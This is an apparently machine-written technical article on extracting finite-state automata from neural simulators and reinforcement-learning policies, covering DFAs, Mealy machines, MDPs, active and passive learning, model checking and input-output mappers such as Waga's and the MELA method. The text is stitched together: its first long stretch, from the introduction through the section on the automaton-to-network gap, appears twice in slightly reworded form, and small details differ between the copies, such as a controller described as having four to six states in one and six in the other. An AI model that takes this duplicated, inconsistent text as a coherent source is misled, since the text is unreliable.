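# Learning Automata from Neural Simulators and Policies by Queries and Sampled Traces

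## Automata, neural simulators and two ways of learning

Automata learning methods build a finite-state machine from a system's observed behaviour, without needing access to its source code. The machine has a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state, and usually an output, for every combination of state and input. Engineers have used these methods to find bugs in network protocol implementations and to help restructure the software of embedded controllers. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) lists both uses among the field's successes.

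Since the 1990s researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks. A neural dynamics model, or neural simulator, is a trained network that predicts the next observation or state from the history and the current input, such as the position of a robot arm after a motor command. A policy is a rule, now usually a network, that chooses an action based on the observations so far. Anyone with such a network can run it millions of times, but its weights contain no list of the situations it distinguishes, and tests cover only the sequences that somebody tried.

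Some tools analyse the weights directly. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the most mature of these check one decision at a time, testing whether any input in a given region can make the policy choose an unsafe action. Exact checks can take time exponential in the size of the network. They also don't establish safety over many steps, because a policy that is robust at every step may still reach an unsafe state as small errors compound.

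A small automaton makes the many-step question tractable. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies for planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. For one problem with about 314,000 states and 158,000 possible observations, they could only estimate the network's value (its expected reward) from 512 simulated runs. They then extracted a controller with four memory states that imitated the network, and a program could compute this controller's value exactly. The estimate and the exact value were both 0.85. A leading planner that searched for a controller directly reached 0.58 in half an hour.

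### What the automaton describes

The system under learning is the black box from which a learner builds the automaton. If the system is a simulator, the automaton reads commands and outputs predicted observations, and an analyst can ask what the simulated plant may do under any sequence of commands. If the system is a policy, the automaton reads observations and outputs actions. The analyst can look for a sequence of observations that leads to a bad action, though some of these sequences may never occur in any environment.

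Most safety questions concern the closed loop, in which the policy's actions feed the simulator and the simulator's observations feed the policy. This loop has few outside inputs, perhaps only a disturbance or a goal, or none. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) studies a case close to this one. Its method, CASTLE, learns a model of an environment from the trajectories of an agent acting in it, which provide evidence only about the parts of the environment the agent visited.

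### Words and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of them. With the alphabet {fill, drain}, "fill fill drain" is a word of length three.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where Q is a finite set of states, Σ is an alphabet, δ is a function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, q₀ is the start state, and F is the set of accepting states. A DFA accepts a word if reading the word from q₀ ends in a state in F, and its language is the set of words it accepts. For example, a DFA could start in an accepting state "safe" and move to a rejecting state "failed" only when it reads the symbol "overflow", with no way back. Its language is the set of words that don't contain "overflow".

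A Mealy machine (Q, q₀, I, O, δ, λ) gives outputs in place of a verdict: for each state and input in I, λ gives one output from O. A tank that holds two units makes a Mealy machine with states 0, 1 and 2. The input "fill" raises the level and outputs "ok", except in state 2, where it outputs "overflow" and the level stays put; "drain" lowers the level if it can and outputs "ok". (A Moore machine attaches the output to the state instead, and translation between the two forms is routine.)

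Neither machine can model random behaviour. A Markov decision process (MDP) gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a labelled MDP also attaches an observation to every state. A labelled MDP is deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a faulty coffee machine. After a coin and a button press, it outputs "coffee" with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it resets and outputs "init". The outcome is random, but an observer can always tell the machine's new state from the output, so the learner does not have to guess at hidden states.

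### A network as a state machine

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) represents a word-classifying recurrent network as a tuple (k, f, h₀, g) whose parts correspond to those of a DFA.

| Part | DFA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| States | a finite set Q | vectors of k real numbers |
| Start | q₀ | h₀ |
| Update on symbol a | from q to δ(q, a) | from h to f(h, a) |
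| Read-out | is q in F? | g(h), which is 0 or 1 |

In a recurrent simulator, g returns a predicted observation instead of a bit. A feed-forward simulator that takes its last prediction as the current state also fits the scheme, with that prediction replacing h.

The difference lies in the first row. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes such a network as a deterministic but possibly infinite state machine. On a real computer the number of states is finite, but this helps little because a hidden vector of 64 single-precision numbers has 2²⁰⁴⁸ bit patterns.

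In the other direction, a network can represent an automaton exactly. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, train networks with the update hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁, with one matrix per input symbol. If h and every column of each matrix each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the multiplication looks up the next state in a transition table. A machine with d states therefore fits into a network of dimension d. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, prove a similar result for linear state-space models, a family of recurrent networks. Their construction is less surprising than it sounds, because the input vector already encodes the machine's current state alongside the input symbol.

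Training may not find these solutions. When Fishell and colleagues trained state-space models by gradient descent on data from finite-state systems, the models needed orders of magnitude more data than automata learning did and failed to learn the state structure. A network may therefore perform a finite-state task using an internal mechanism quite different from an automaton.

### When two histories are the same state

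The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, explains why a three-state machine can stand in for a network with an astronomical number of hidden vectors. Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. In the tank, "fill" and "fill fill drain" lead to the same state because both leave one unit. The empty history and "fill" lead to different states, but it takes two more fills to distinguish them. The first outputs "ok" in both cases, while the second outputs "ok" after the empty history and "overflow" after "fill". If grouping equivalent histories in this way gives finitely many classes, a finite machine exists, and the classes are the states of the smallest one. For MDPs, Tappler and Aichernig's group adapt the definition by requiring that the two histories end in the same output and that every continuation gives the same output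 probabilities after both.

As *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, if two histories produce the same hidden vector, the network will respond identically to any further input, so both histories lead to the same state. The converse does not hold, because different vectors may still represent one state. A network might store the tank's level as 0.98 after one history and 1.03 after another without any effect on its outputs. The automaton needs only one state for both vectors, so it can have fewer states than the network has hidden vectors.

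Sampling can also mislead here. Suppose the stored level rises by 0.001 with each fill-and-drain pair, and the network reports an overflow above 2.5. Its output then matches the three-state machine's on every input sequence shorter than about a thousand symbols, but differs on some longer ones.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop disks into seven columns of 1,000 cells each until the board is full, and the true state is the number of disks in each column. A model that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Boards in different states can be distinguished only by a sequence of further moves long enough to fill a column. High one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model, or an automaton learned from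 it, has the right states.

### Model checking

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks whether a finite machine satisfies a property. The analyst writes the property as a DFA, such as the overflow automaton above, that accepts all permitted sequences of inputs and outputs. The model checker swaps the DFA's accepting and rejecting states so that it accepts exactly the forbidden sequences. It then runs the DFA in step with the machine and searches for a reachable pair of states in which the DFA's state is accepting. The search takes time linear in the number of pairs and transitions. If there is no such pair, no input sequence of any length violates the property. Otherwise, the path to the pair is a counterexample, such as "fill fill fill" for the tank.

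With probabilities the answer is a number. The controller that Hudák and colleagues extract runs inside a known model of the environment. In environment state s, with observation z and memory state n, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to memory state n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). The two together make a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices:

T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

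The chain has at most as many states as the number of environment states times the number of memory states, and solving a system of linear equations gives the expected reward from the start. If the network's continuous hidden vector replaces n, the state space is no longer finite, so Hudák and colleagues had to use simulation for the network itself.

### Choosing the inputs or taking the traces

In active learning, the learner chooses the inputs. It resets the system, runs an input sequence and records the outputs, then uses them to choose the next sequence. This is called an output query, or a membership query when the answer is yes or no. Periodically, the learner proposes an automaton and asks an equivalence query, which checks whether the automaton agrees with the system on every input sequence and, if not, returns a sequence on which they differ. If both kinds of query are answered correctly,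 the classic algorithm L\* always finds the smallest DFA for any regular language (a language that some DFA accepts).

Neural networks suit this arrangement better than most physical systems. Restoring h₀ resets them, queries run in large batches, and fixed weights give the same output every time unless the network's outputs are random samples. Weiss and colleagues use the trained network to answer membership queries. Equivalence queries are harder, and they approximate them because they consider exact answers likely to be intractable for a recurrent network. Pellen and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can be sure that a model learned from a black box is correct without a strong assumption, such as a bound on the number of states in the black box.

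Passive learning uses recorded traces, which may come from logs or from a policy's training runs, and needs neither resets nor access to the system. ALERGIA and its relatives are passive algorithms. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) introduced one of them, IOALERGIA, for deterministic labelled MDPs. The traces must cover the behaviour of interest. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) illustrate their software with a car whose alarm sounds when somebody opens a locked door. If nobody did so while the logger was running, the traces contain no evidence that the alarm exists.

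More data alone does not solve this problem. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches every step of the correct 11-state controller on all numbers of up to three digits, but stops too early on longer numbers. Even a complete set of traces for the short numbers therefore cannot distinguish the two controllers.

The obvious remedy is to let the learner query the missing cases. In experiments with roughly equal amounts of data, Tappler and colleagues got more accurate MDPs from their active algorithm than from IOALERGIA. When the system is a policy, though, a learner that chooses its queries freely may use them on observation sequences that cannot occur. CASTLE falls between passive and active learning. It learns a first model passively, computes a policy from it, and uses that policy to collect more traces in the environment.

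### From the automaton to the network, and from the network to the world

A model checker proves properties of the automaton. Whether they also hold for the network depends on how closely the two agree, and any disagreement is the automaton-to-network gap. Papazov and colleagues prove that the controllers they extracted correctly carry out addition, multiplication and the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines on inputs of any length. To transfer a proof to the trained network, they need a further assumption, for instance that no future run will leave the transition graph they built from sampled runs. In one experiment that graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which is encouraging, but the sample is still finite.

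Sometimes an engineer can avoid the gap by deploying the automaton instead of the network. The exact value then applies to the deployed controller, and the only harm from imperfect imitation is worse performance. On one of Hudák and colleagues' smaller problems, an extracted controller with four to six states scored −51.5, compared with about −48.2 for the network.

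## Automata, neural simulators and two ways of learning

Automata learning methods build a finite-state machine from a system's observed behaviour, without needing access to its source code. The machine has a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state, and usually an output, for each state and input. Engineers have used these methods to find bugs in implementations of network protocols and to help restructure the software of embedded controllers. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) lists both uses among the field's successes.

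Since the 1990s, researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks. A neural dynamics model, or neural simulator, is a trained network that uses the history and the current input to predict the next observation or state, such as the position of a robot arm after a motor command. A policy is a rule, now usually a network, that chooses an action based on the observations so far. Anyone with such a network can run it millions of times, but its weights do not list the situations it distinguishes, and tests cover only the sequences that somebody tried.

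Some tools analyse a network's weights directly. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the most mature of these check whether any input in a given region can make the policy choose an unsafe action in a single decision. The time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network. These checks also don't establish that the policy is safe over many steps, because a policy that is robust at every single step may still reach an unsafe state as small errors compound.

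A small automaton makes the many-step question tractable. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent policies for planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. For one problem, with about 314,000 states and 158,000 possible observations, they could only estimate the network's value (its expected reward) from 512 simulated runs. They then extracted a controller with four memory states that imitated the network, and a program could compute this controller's value exactly. The network's estimated value and the controller's exact value were both 0.85. A leading planner that searched for a controller directly reached 0.58 in half an hour.

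### What the automaton describes

The system under learning is the black box from which a learner builds the automaton. If the system is a simulator, the automaton takes commands as input and outputs predicted observations, so an analyst can examine what the simulated plant may do under any sequence of commands. If the system is a policy, the automaton takes observations as input and outputs actions. The analyst can then look for a sequence of observations that leads to a bad action, though some of these sequences may never occur in any environment.

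Most safety questions concern the closed loop, in which the simulator receives the policy's actions and returns observations to it. This leaves few outside inputs, perhaps only a disturbance or a goal, or none at all. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a method for a similar setting that learns a model of an environment from the trajectories of an agent acting in it. These trajectories provide evidence only about the parts of the environment the agent visited.

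### Words and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of them. With the alphabet {fill, drain}, "fill fill drain" is a word of length three.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F), where Q is a finite set of states, Σ is an alphabet, δ is a function from a state and a symbol to the next state, q₀ is the start state, and F is the set of accepting states. It accepts a word if reading the word from q₀ ends in a state in F, and its language is the set of words it accepts. For example, a DFA might start in an accepting state "safe" and move to a rejecting state "failed" only on the symbol "overflow", with no transition back. Its language is the set of words that don't contain "overflow".

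A Mealy machine (Q, q₀, I, O, δ, λ) gives outputs in place of a verdict: for each state and each input in I, λ gives one output from O. A tank that holds two units makes a Mealy machine with states 0, 1 and 2. The input "fill" raises the level and outputs "ok", except in state 2, where it outputs "overflow" and the level stays put; "drain" lowers the level if it can and outputs "ok". (A Moore machine attaches the output to the state instead, and translation between the two forms is routine.)

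Neither machine can represent random behaviour. A Markov decision process, or MDP, gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a labelled MDP also attaches an observation to every state. A labelled MDP is deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) give the example of a faulty coffee machine in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*. After a coin and a button press, it outputs "coffee" with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it resets and outputs "init". The outcome is random, but the observer can always tell from the output which state the machine is in, so the learner does not have to guess at hidden states.

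### A network as a state machine

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) defines a word-classifying recurrent network as a tuple (k, f, h₀, g), each part of which corresponds to a part of a DFA.

| Part | DFA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| States | a finite set Q | vectors of k real numbers |
| Start | q₀ | h₀ |
| Update on symbol a | from q to δ(q, a) | from h to f(h, a) |
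| Read-out | is q in F? | g(h), which is 0 or 1 |

In a recurrent simulator, g returns a predicted observation instead of a bit. A feed-forward simulator that uses its last prediction as the current state also fits the scheme, with that prediction replacing h.

The difference lies in the first row. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes such a network as a deterministic but possibly infinite state machine. On a real computer the number of states is finite, but a hidden vector of 64 single-precision numbers still has 2²⁰⁴⁸ bit patterns, far too many to enumerate.

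Conversely, a network can reproduce an automaton exactly. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, train networks with the update hₜ = A[xₜ]hₜ₋₁, using one matrix per input symbol. If h and every column of each matrix contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the multiplication is a look-up in a transition table, so a network of dimension d can represent a machine with d states. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, prove a similar result for linear state-space models, a family of recurrent networks. Their result is less surprising than it sounds because the input vector in their construction already encodes the machine's current state alongside the input symbol.

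Training may not find these solutions. When Fishell and colleagues trained state-space models by gradient descent on data from finite-state systems, the models needed orders of magnitude more data than automata learning did and failed to learn the state structure. A network that performs a finite-state task may use a quite different mechanism internally.

### When two histories are the same state

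The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, explains why a three-state machine can nevertheless stand in for a network with an astronomical number of hidden vectors. Two histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. In the tank, "fill" and "fill fill drain" both leave one unit, so any further inputs produce the same outputs after either. The empty history and "fill" lead to different states, but one more "fill" does not distinguish them because the output is "ok" both times. Two more fills do, producing "ok ok" after the empty history and "ok overflow" after "fill". If the histories fall into finitely many such classes, a finite machine exists, and the classes are the states of the smallest one. Tappler and colleagues extend the definition to MDPs by requiring that the two histories end in the same output and that every continuation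 gives the same output probabilities after both.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that if two histories produce the same hidden vector in a network, they will keep matching when followed by the same input. But different vectors may also represent the same state. For example, a network might store the tank's level as 0.98 after one history and 1.03 after another without any effect on its outputs. An automaton can merge such vectors into one state, so it needs fewer states than the network has vectors.

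Sampling can also mislead here. Suppose the stored level rises by 0.001 with each fill-and-drain pair, and the network reports an overflow above 2.5. The network then agrees with the three-state machine on every input sequence shorter than about a thousand symbols, but disagrees on some longer ones.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. Two players drop disks into seven columns of 1,000 cells each until the board is full, so the true state is the height of each column. A model that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Only a continuation long enough to fill a column can distinguish boards with different heights. High one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model, or an automaton learned from it, has the right states.

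### Model checking

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks whether a finite machine satisfies a property. The analyst writes the property as a DFA that accepts all permitted sequences of inputs and outputs, such as the overflow automaton above. The model checker swaps the DFA's accepting and rejecting states, so that it accepts exactly the forbidden sequences. It then runs this DFA in step with the machine and searches for a reachable pair of states in which the DFA accepts. The search takes time linear in the size of the combined machine. If there is no such pair, no input sequence of any length violates the property. If there is one, the path to it is a counterexample, such as "fill fill fill" for the tank.

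With probabilities the answer is a number. The controller that Hudák and colleagues extract runs inside a known model of the environment. In environment state s, with observation z and memory state n, it takes action a with probability δ(a | n, z) and moves to memory state n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z). The two together make a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices:

T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

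The number of states in the chain is at most the number of environment states times the number of memory states, and the expected reward from the start can be found by solving a system of linear equations. If the network's continuous hidden vector replaces n, the state space is no longer finite, which is why the network's own value was only estimated from simulations.

### Choosing the inputs or taking the traces

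In active learning, the learner chooses the inputs. It runs a sequence from a reset, records the outputs (an output query, or a membership query when the answer is yes or no), and uses them to choose the next sequence. At intervals it proposes a hypothesis automaton and makes an equivalence query to find out whether the automaton agrees with the system on every input sequence and, if not, where they differ. If both kinds of query are answered correctly, the classic algorithm, L\*, always finds the smallest DFA for any regular language, meaning any language that some DFA accepts.

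Neural networks suit this arrangement better than most physical systems do. A reset means restoring h₀, queries run in large batches, and fixed weights give the same output every time unless the network's outputs are sampled at random. Weiss and colleagues let the trained network answer the membership queries. The equivalence query is harder. They consider it likely to be intractable for a recurrent network, so they approximate it. Pellen and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can be sure of a model learned from a black box without a strong assumption about the black box, such as a bound on its number of states.

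Passive learning needs only recorded traces, which may come from logs or from a policy's training runs. It requires neither resets nor any access to the system. ALERGIA and related algorithms work this way, including IOALERGIA, which *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) introduced for deterministic labelled MDPs. However, the traces have to cover the behaviour of interest. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) illustrates its software with a car whose alarm sounds when somebody opens the locked car. If nobody did so during logging, the traces contain no evidence that the alarm exists.

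More data alone does not solve this problem. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the correct 11-state controller at every step on all numbers of up to three digits, so even a complete record of those cases cannot distinguish the two. On longer numbers, the 14-state controller stops too early.

The learner can remedy this by asking for the missing cases. In experiments with roughly equal amounts of data, Tappler and colleagues got more accurate MDPs from their active algorithm than from IOALERGIA. When the system is a policy, though, a learner that chooses its own queries may ask about observation sequences that cannot occur. CASTLE, which falls between passive and active learning, learns a first model passively, computes a policy from that model, and uses the policy to collect further traces in the environment.

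### From automaton to network, and from network to world

A model checker establishes properties of the automaton. Whether they also hold for the network depends on how closely the two agree, and any disagreement is the automaton-to-network gap. Papazov and colleagues prove that the controllers they extracted correctly carry out addition, multiplication and the simulation of arbitrary Turing machines on inputs of any length. They acknowledge that transferring a proof to the trained network requires a further assumption, for instance that no future run will leave the transition graph they built from sampled runs. In one experiment that graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the assumption, because the sample is finite.

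Sometimes an engineer can avoid the gap by deploying the automaton and discarding the network. The exact value then applies to the deployed controller, and imperfect imitation lowers performance without making that value wrong. On one of the smaller problems that Hudák and colleagues tried, a six-state controller scored −51.5, compared with about −48.2 for the network.

An automaton learned from a simulator describes the simulator, which may differ from the real environment. Querying the simulator cannot measure this difference, called the network-to-world gap. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The predicted next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs bore little resemblance to the real one. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers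 above other streets, and the models' route planning broke down when detours were introduced. An automaton that reproduced such a transformer's behaviour exactly would also contain the impossible streets, and a model checker could prove that a route exists along one of them.

A person can at least inspect such an automaton and notice what is wrong. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks that had classified every training and test word correctly, and in doing so found other words that the networks misclassified.

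## Turning continuous inputs and outputs into finite alphabets

A learning algorithm reads and writes symbols from a finite alphabet, while a neural simulator takes and returns real numbers. A mapper translates between them. It turns each symbol from the learner into a signal value for the network, then turns the network's prediction into an output symbol for the learner. The idea comes from work on communication protocols, whose messages carry data such as sequence numbers. *Generating Models of Infinite-State Communication Protocols using Regular Inference with Abstraction* adapted predicate abstraction to handle such data. This technique records whether a few chosen conditions hold and ignores the exact values.

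The learned automaton describes the network and the mapper together, so the choice of mapper limits what an analyst can find out. This limit is set before the learner runs any queries.

### Input map, output map and sampling period

Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, defines a simple mapper for simulators of cars and other physical systems. Let X be the set of input variables and Y the set of output variables. The input map I: Σ → ℝ^X gives each symbol in a finite alphabet Σ one value for every input variable. The output map O: ℝ^Y → P(AP) takes the output values and returns the set of atomic propositions that hold, where an atomic proposition is a yes-or-no condition such as "the speed is below 100". If M is the simulator, the learner sees the function that takes a word w to

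O(M(I(w))),

with I and O applied to each element of the sequence in turn.

This definition assumes a constant sampling period, so each symbol lasts one period and the mapper reads the output once per period. A neural simulator usually has a fixed time step, and the sampling period can't be shorter than that. A longer period makes the words shorter, but the learner gets no data on anything that begins and ends between two readings.

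For example, a neural simulator might predict the temperature of a heated tank that starts at 20 degrees. Its input is the temperature change requested for the next step, and its outputs are the new temperature and an alarm signal between 0 and 1. The temperature stays between 20 and 40, and heating at 40 sets off the alarm. The input map sends the symbol h to +10 and c to −10. The output map discards the temperature and returns "alarm" if the signal is above 0.5 and "ok" otherwise. With these two inputs the simulator can only reach 20, 30 and 40 degrees, so it behaves as a Mealy machine with three states.

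| Temperature | On h | On c |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | go to 30, output "ok" | stay at 20, output "ok" |
| 30 | go to 40, output "ok" | go to 20, output "ok" |
| 40 | stay at 40, output "alarm" | go to 30, output "ok" |

Apart from the labels, this is the same machine as the water tank above.

### What the choices cost

Every extra symbol requires more queries, because the learner has to find a transition for each symbol in each state. The number of symbols also multiplies across variables, so three inputs with five values each make 125 symbols.

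*Learning a Behavior Model of Hybrid Systems* (Aichernig, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) uses a small alphabet to learn Mealy machines from a simulation of two remote-controlled trucks, one following the other. Each of the six input symbols sets the leader's acceleration and how long it lasts. For example, "fast-acc" means 1.5 m/s² for two steps of 250 milliseconds. The outputs are seven ranges of the distance between the trucks, the lowest of which is "crash", and "reverse", which means the leader is rolling backwards. Even with this small alphabet, the hypothesis had 6,011 states after about 260,000 tests and was still incomplete. It was good enough for the paper's purpose of exploring the simulation and collecting training data for a recurrent network.

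The thresholds in the output map should come from the property the analyst wants to check. Waga uses the coarsest division of the output space that fits the inequalities in the properties. One set of properties contains nine possible speed limits between 100 and 120, so Waga divides speed into ten ranges. In the heated tank, checking that the alarm never sounds requires only the alarm signal. To check that the temperature never exceeds 35 for two steps in a row, the output map would also need a threshold at 35. Extra thresholds can enlarge the machine, because two histories that look equivalent under a coarse output map may look different under a finer one.

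The duration of each input symbol also matters. Aichernig and colleagues began with five symbols. They noticed in the learned automata that collisions were more likely after several steps at constant speed, so they added a symbol for eight such steps. Four short symbols in a row could already express this, but the new symbol made the dangerous behaviour reachable with a single input. However, the mapper reads the output only once per symbol, shortly before the symbol ends, so it would miss a distance that became too small and recovered within the new symbol's two seconds.

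*Action Codes* (2023) develops a theory of mappers in which one symbol stands for a sequence of concrete actions. It builds on prefix codes, in which no code word is the beginning of another, so a recording can be translated into symbols in only one way. The truck alphabet lacks this property, since eight steps at constant speed could be one long symbol or four short ones. This isn't a problem while the learner chooses the symbols, but it would make recorded traces ambiguous.

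### Mappers with memory

Waga's mapper is stateless, so it translates a symbol or a value the same way every time. A stateful mapper also uses what happened earlier in the run. The truck mapper has a little of this memory. After it outputs "crash" or "reverse", it repeats that output until the next reset, whatever the trucks do. To the learner, this is a state with no way out, so it makes no further queries about what happens after a crash.

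Mappers for protocols rely more on memory. A mapper can store the last sequence number and report to the learner only whether the next message carries the expected one. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager, in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata*, call such abstractions the key to scaling active learning to realistic applications, citing learned models of fragments of TCP and SIP, two widely used internet protocols. For a neural simulator, a stateful mapper could compare each prediction with the previous one and output "rising" or "falling". The drawback is that some states of the learned automaton may then reflect the mapper's memory rather than anything in the network, as the trucks' trap state does.

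### When the steps do not line up

The heated tank has only three states because heating and cooling change the temperature by the same amount. Suppose the network had learned that c removes 7 degrees, with the temperature still kept between 20 and 40. Heating and then cooling would take the tank from 20 to 23 degrees, and repeating this would take it to 26 and then 29. With other sequences, the tank could reach all 21 whole-degree temperatures from 20 to 40.

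All 21 temperatures also matter, even though the output map still returns only "ok" or "alarm", because for any two of them, some input sequence produces different outputs. Two heating steps distinguish 29 from 30, because only a tank that starts at 30 reaches 40 in time to set off the alarm on the second step. Distinguishing 22 from 23 takes at least 18 inputs. The smallest exact Mealy machine therefore has 21 states, although the alphabets and the alarm rule are the same as before. If cooling removed 7.3 degrees, up to 201 temperatures could matter.

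### Apparent nondeterminism

An engineer might use a coarser map to get a small machine back, but this can make a deterministic network look nondeterministic. Suppose the mapper reports the temperature as low (20 to below 30), middle (30 to below 40) or high (40), and the learner treats each band as a state. Cooling from 33 degrees gives 26, which is low, but cooling from 38 gives 31, which is still in the middle band. The learner therefore sees the same input produce different outputs from what looks like the same state.

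The problem can also arise with inputs. Recorded traces contain real-valued commands, so one symbol has to cover a range of them. Suppose h stands for any heating step of 8 to 12 degrees. Starting from 20, three steps of 10 degrees take the tank to 30 and 40 and then set off the alarm. Three steps of 8 degrees take it to 28, 36 and 40, with no alarm. Both traces become the word "h h h", but one ends in "alarm" and the other in "ok", so no deterministic machine can produce both.

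Waga's mapper avoids this second problem because it maps each input symbol to exactly one value. If the network is deterministic, the same word always produces the same outputs, however coarse the output map is. When an active learner using such a mapper gets different outputs for the same word, the likely cause is an incomplete reset or randomly sampled outputs.

There are three remedies, and the tank shows the limits of each.

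- **Refine the map.** Splitting the middle band at 37 makes the result of cooling predictable. But heating from the low band then becomes ambiguous, because 26 leads to 36 and 27 leads to 37. Further splits move the problem again, and the process ends only with 21 separate temperatures. According to the survey *Model Learning* (2019), researchers normally define abstractions by hand, but some tools refine them automatically whenever a coarse abstraction causes nondeterminism.
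- **Add memory.** The learner can let the state depend on earlier symbols as well as the current band. If the tank was high before the last cooling step, it is now at 33, and another cooling step will make it low. Active learners already work this way, since they compare whole histories from a reset. The alphabet stays small, but an exact machine for the tank again needs 21 states.
- **Learn a stochastic model.** The learner can record how often each result occurs, as CASTLE does after clustering similar states. These frequencies depend on who produced the traces. A controller that heats when the tank is low and cools when it is in the middle eventually cycles through all ten middle temperatures. Three of them (37, 38 and 39) stay in the middle after cooling, so the learned probability is 0.3. A controller that keeps heating twice and cooling twice only ever cools the middle band from 33,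 so the learned probability is 0.

The stochastic model can also allow behaviour that is impossible in the simulator. If the tank stays in the middle band after a cooling step with probability 0.3, the model gives a 9% chance that it stays there for two cooling steps in a row. In the simulator, two steps remove 14 degrees and the band is only 10 degrees wide, so the tank always leaves it.

### Inputs that the map leaves out

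Giving each symbol a single value keeps the system deterministic, but the learner never tries the values in between. Suppose the original tank simulator, with 10-degree steps, accepts any requested change between −10 and +10, and a training error makes it sound the alarm whenever somebody heats the tank from 35 degrees. Words made of h and c take the tank only to 20, 30 and 40 degrees, so no query, however long, triggers the error. If a model checker proves a property "for every input sequence", the proof covers only sequences of h and c.

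Practical alphabets have the same gap. Waga's tool FalCAuN tests an automatic transmission with four symbols, in which the throttle and the brake are each fully on or fully off. Waga acknowledges that some violations may need other values. Extreme values are a sensible choice if the system's response grows steadily with its input, but a trained network's response need not. Adding intermediate values narrows the gaps but doesn't close them, and each new value makes learning slower.

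### Learning the intervals from traces

Recorded traces contain whatever values occurred, so someone has to decide which values to group together. In *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning*, Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026) automate this decision with a method called MELA. They tested it on a commercial intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic for attacks, and on a simulated aircraft autopilot. Neither is a neural network, but MELA needs only traces, so an engineer could also apply it to a neural simulator.

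MELA first selects the inputs that the system's requirements mention and those with a high information gain, which measures how much an input's value reduces uncertainty about the system's reported state. For each numeric input, it then trains a decision tree that predicts the reported state by comparing the input's current value with thresholds. MELA keeps a threshold if it leads to a group that contains at least 20% of the data and in which at least 70% of the samples share one state. For the number of traffic flows, it chose thresholds of 454 and 3,500, which gave the symbols low, medium and high.

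Next, MELA checks for the nondeterminism described above. Two traces are inconsistent if they match up to some step and then have the same symbolic input but different outputs. In an example from Ayoughi and colleagues, the interval from 40 to 60 contains both 47 and 52, which lead to different states. MELA lets the tree grow deeper, which might split the interval at 48. It stops at a fixed depth because very fine intervals can fit noise. If inconsistencies remain, it repeatedly deletes the trace that conflicts with the most others.

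MELA had to delete only 0.1% of the traces in the experiments. Ayoughi and colleagues justify deletion as a way to deal with noisy or unstable systems. A deterministic neural simulator has no such noise, so any remaining inconsistency would mean that the alphabet misses a real distinction, and deleting the trace would hide this.

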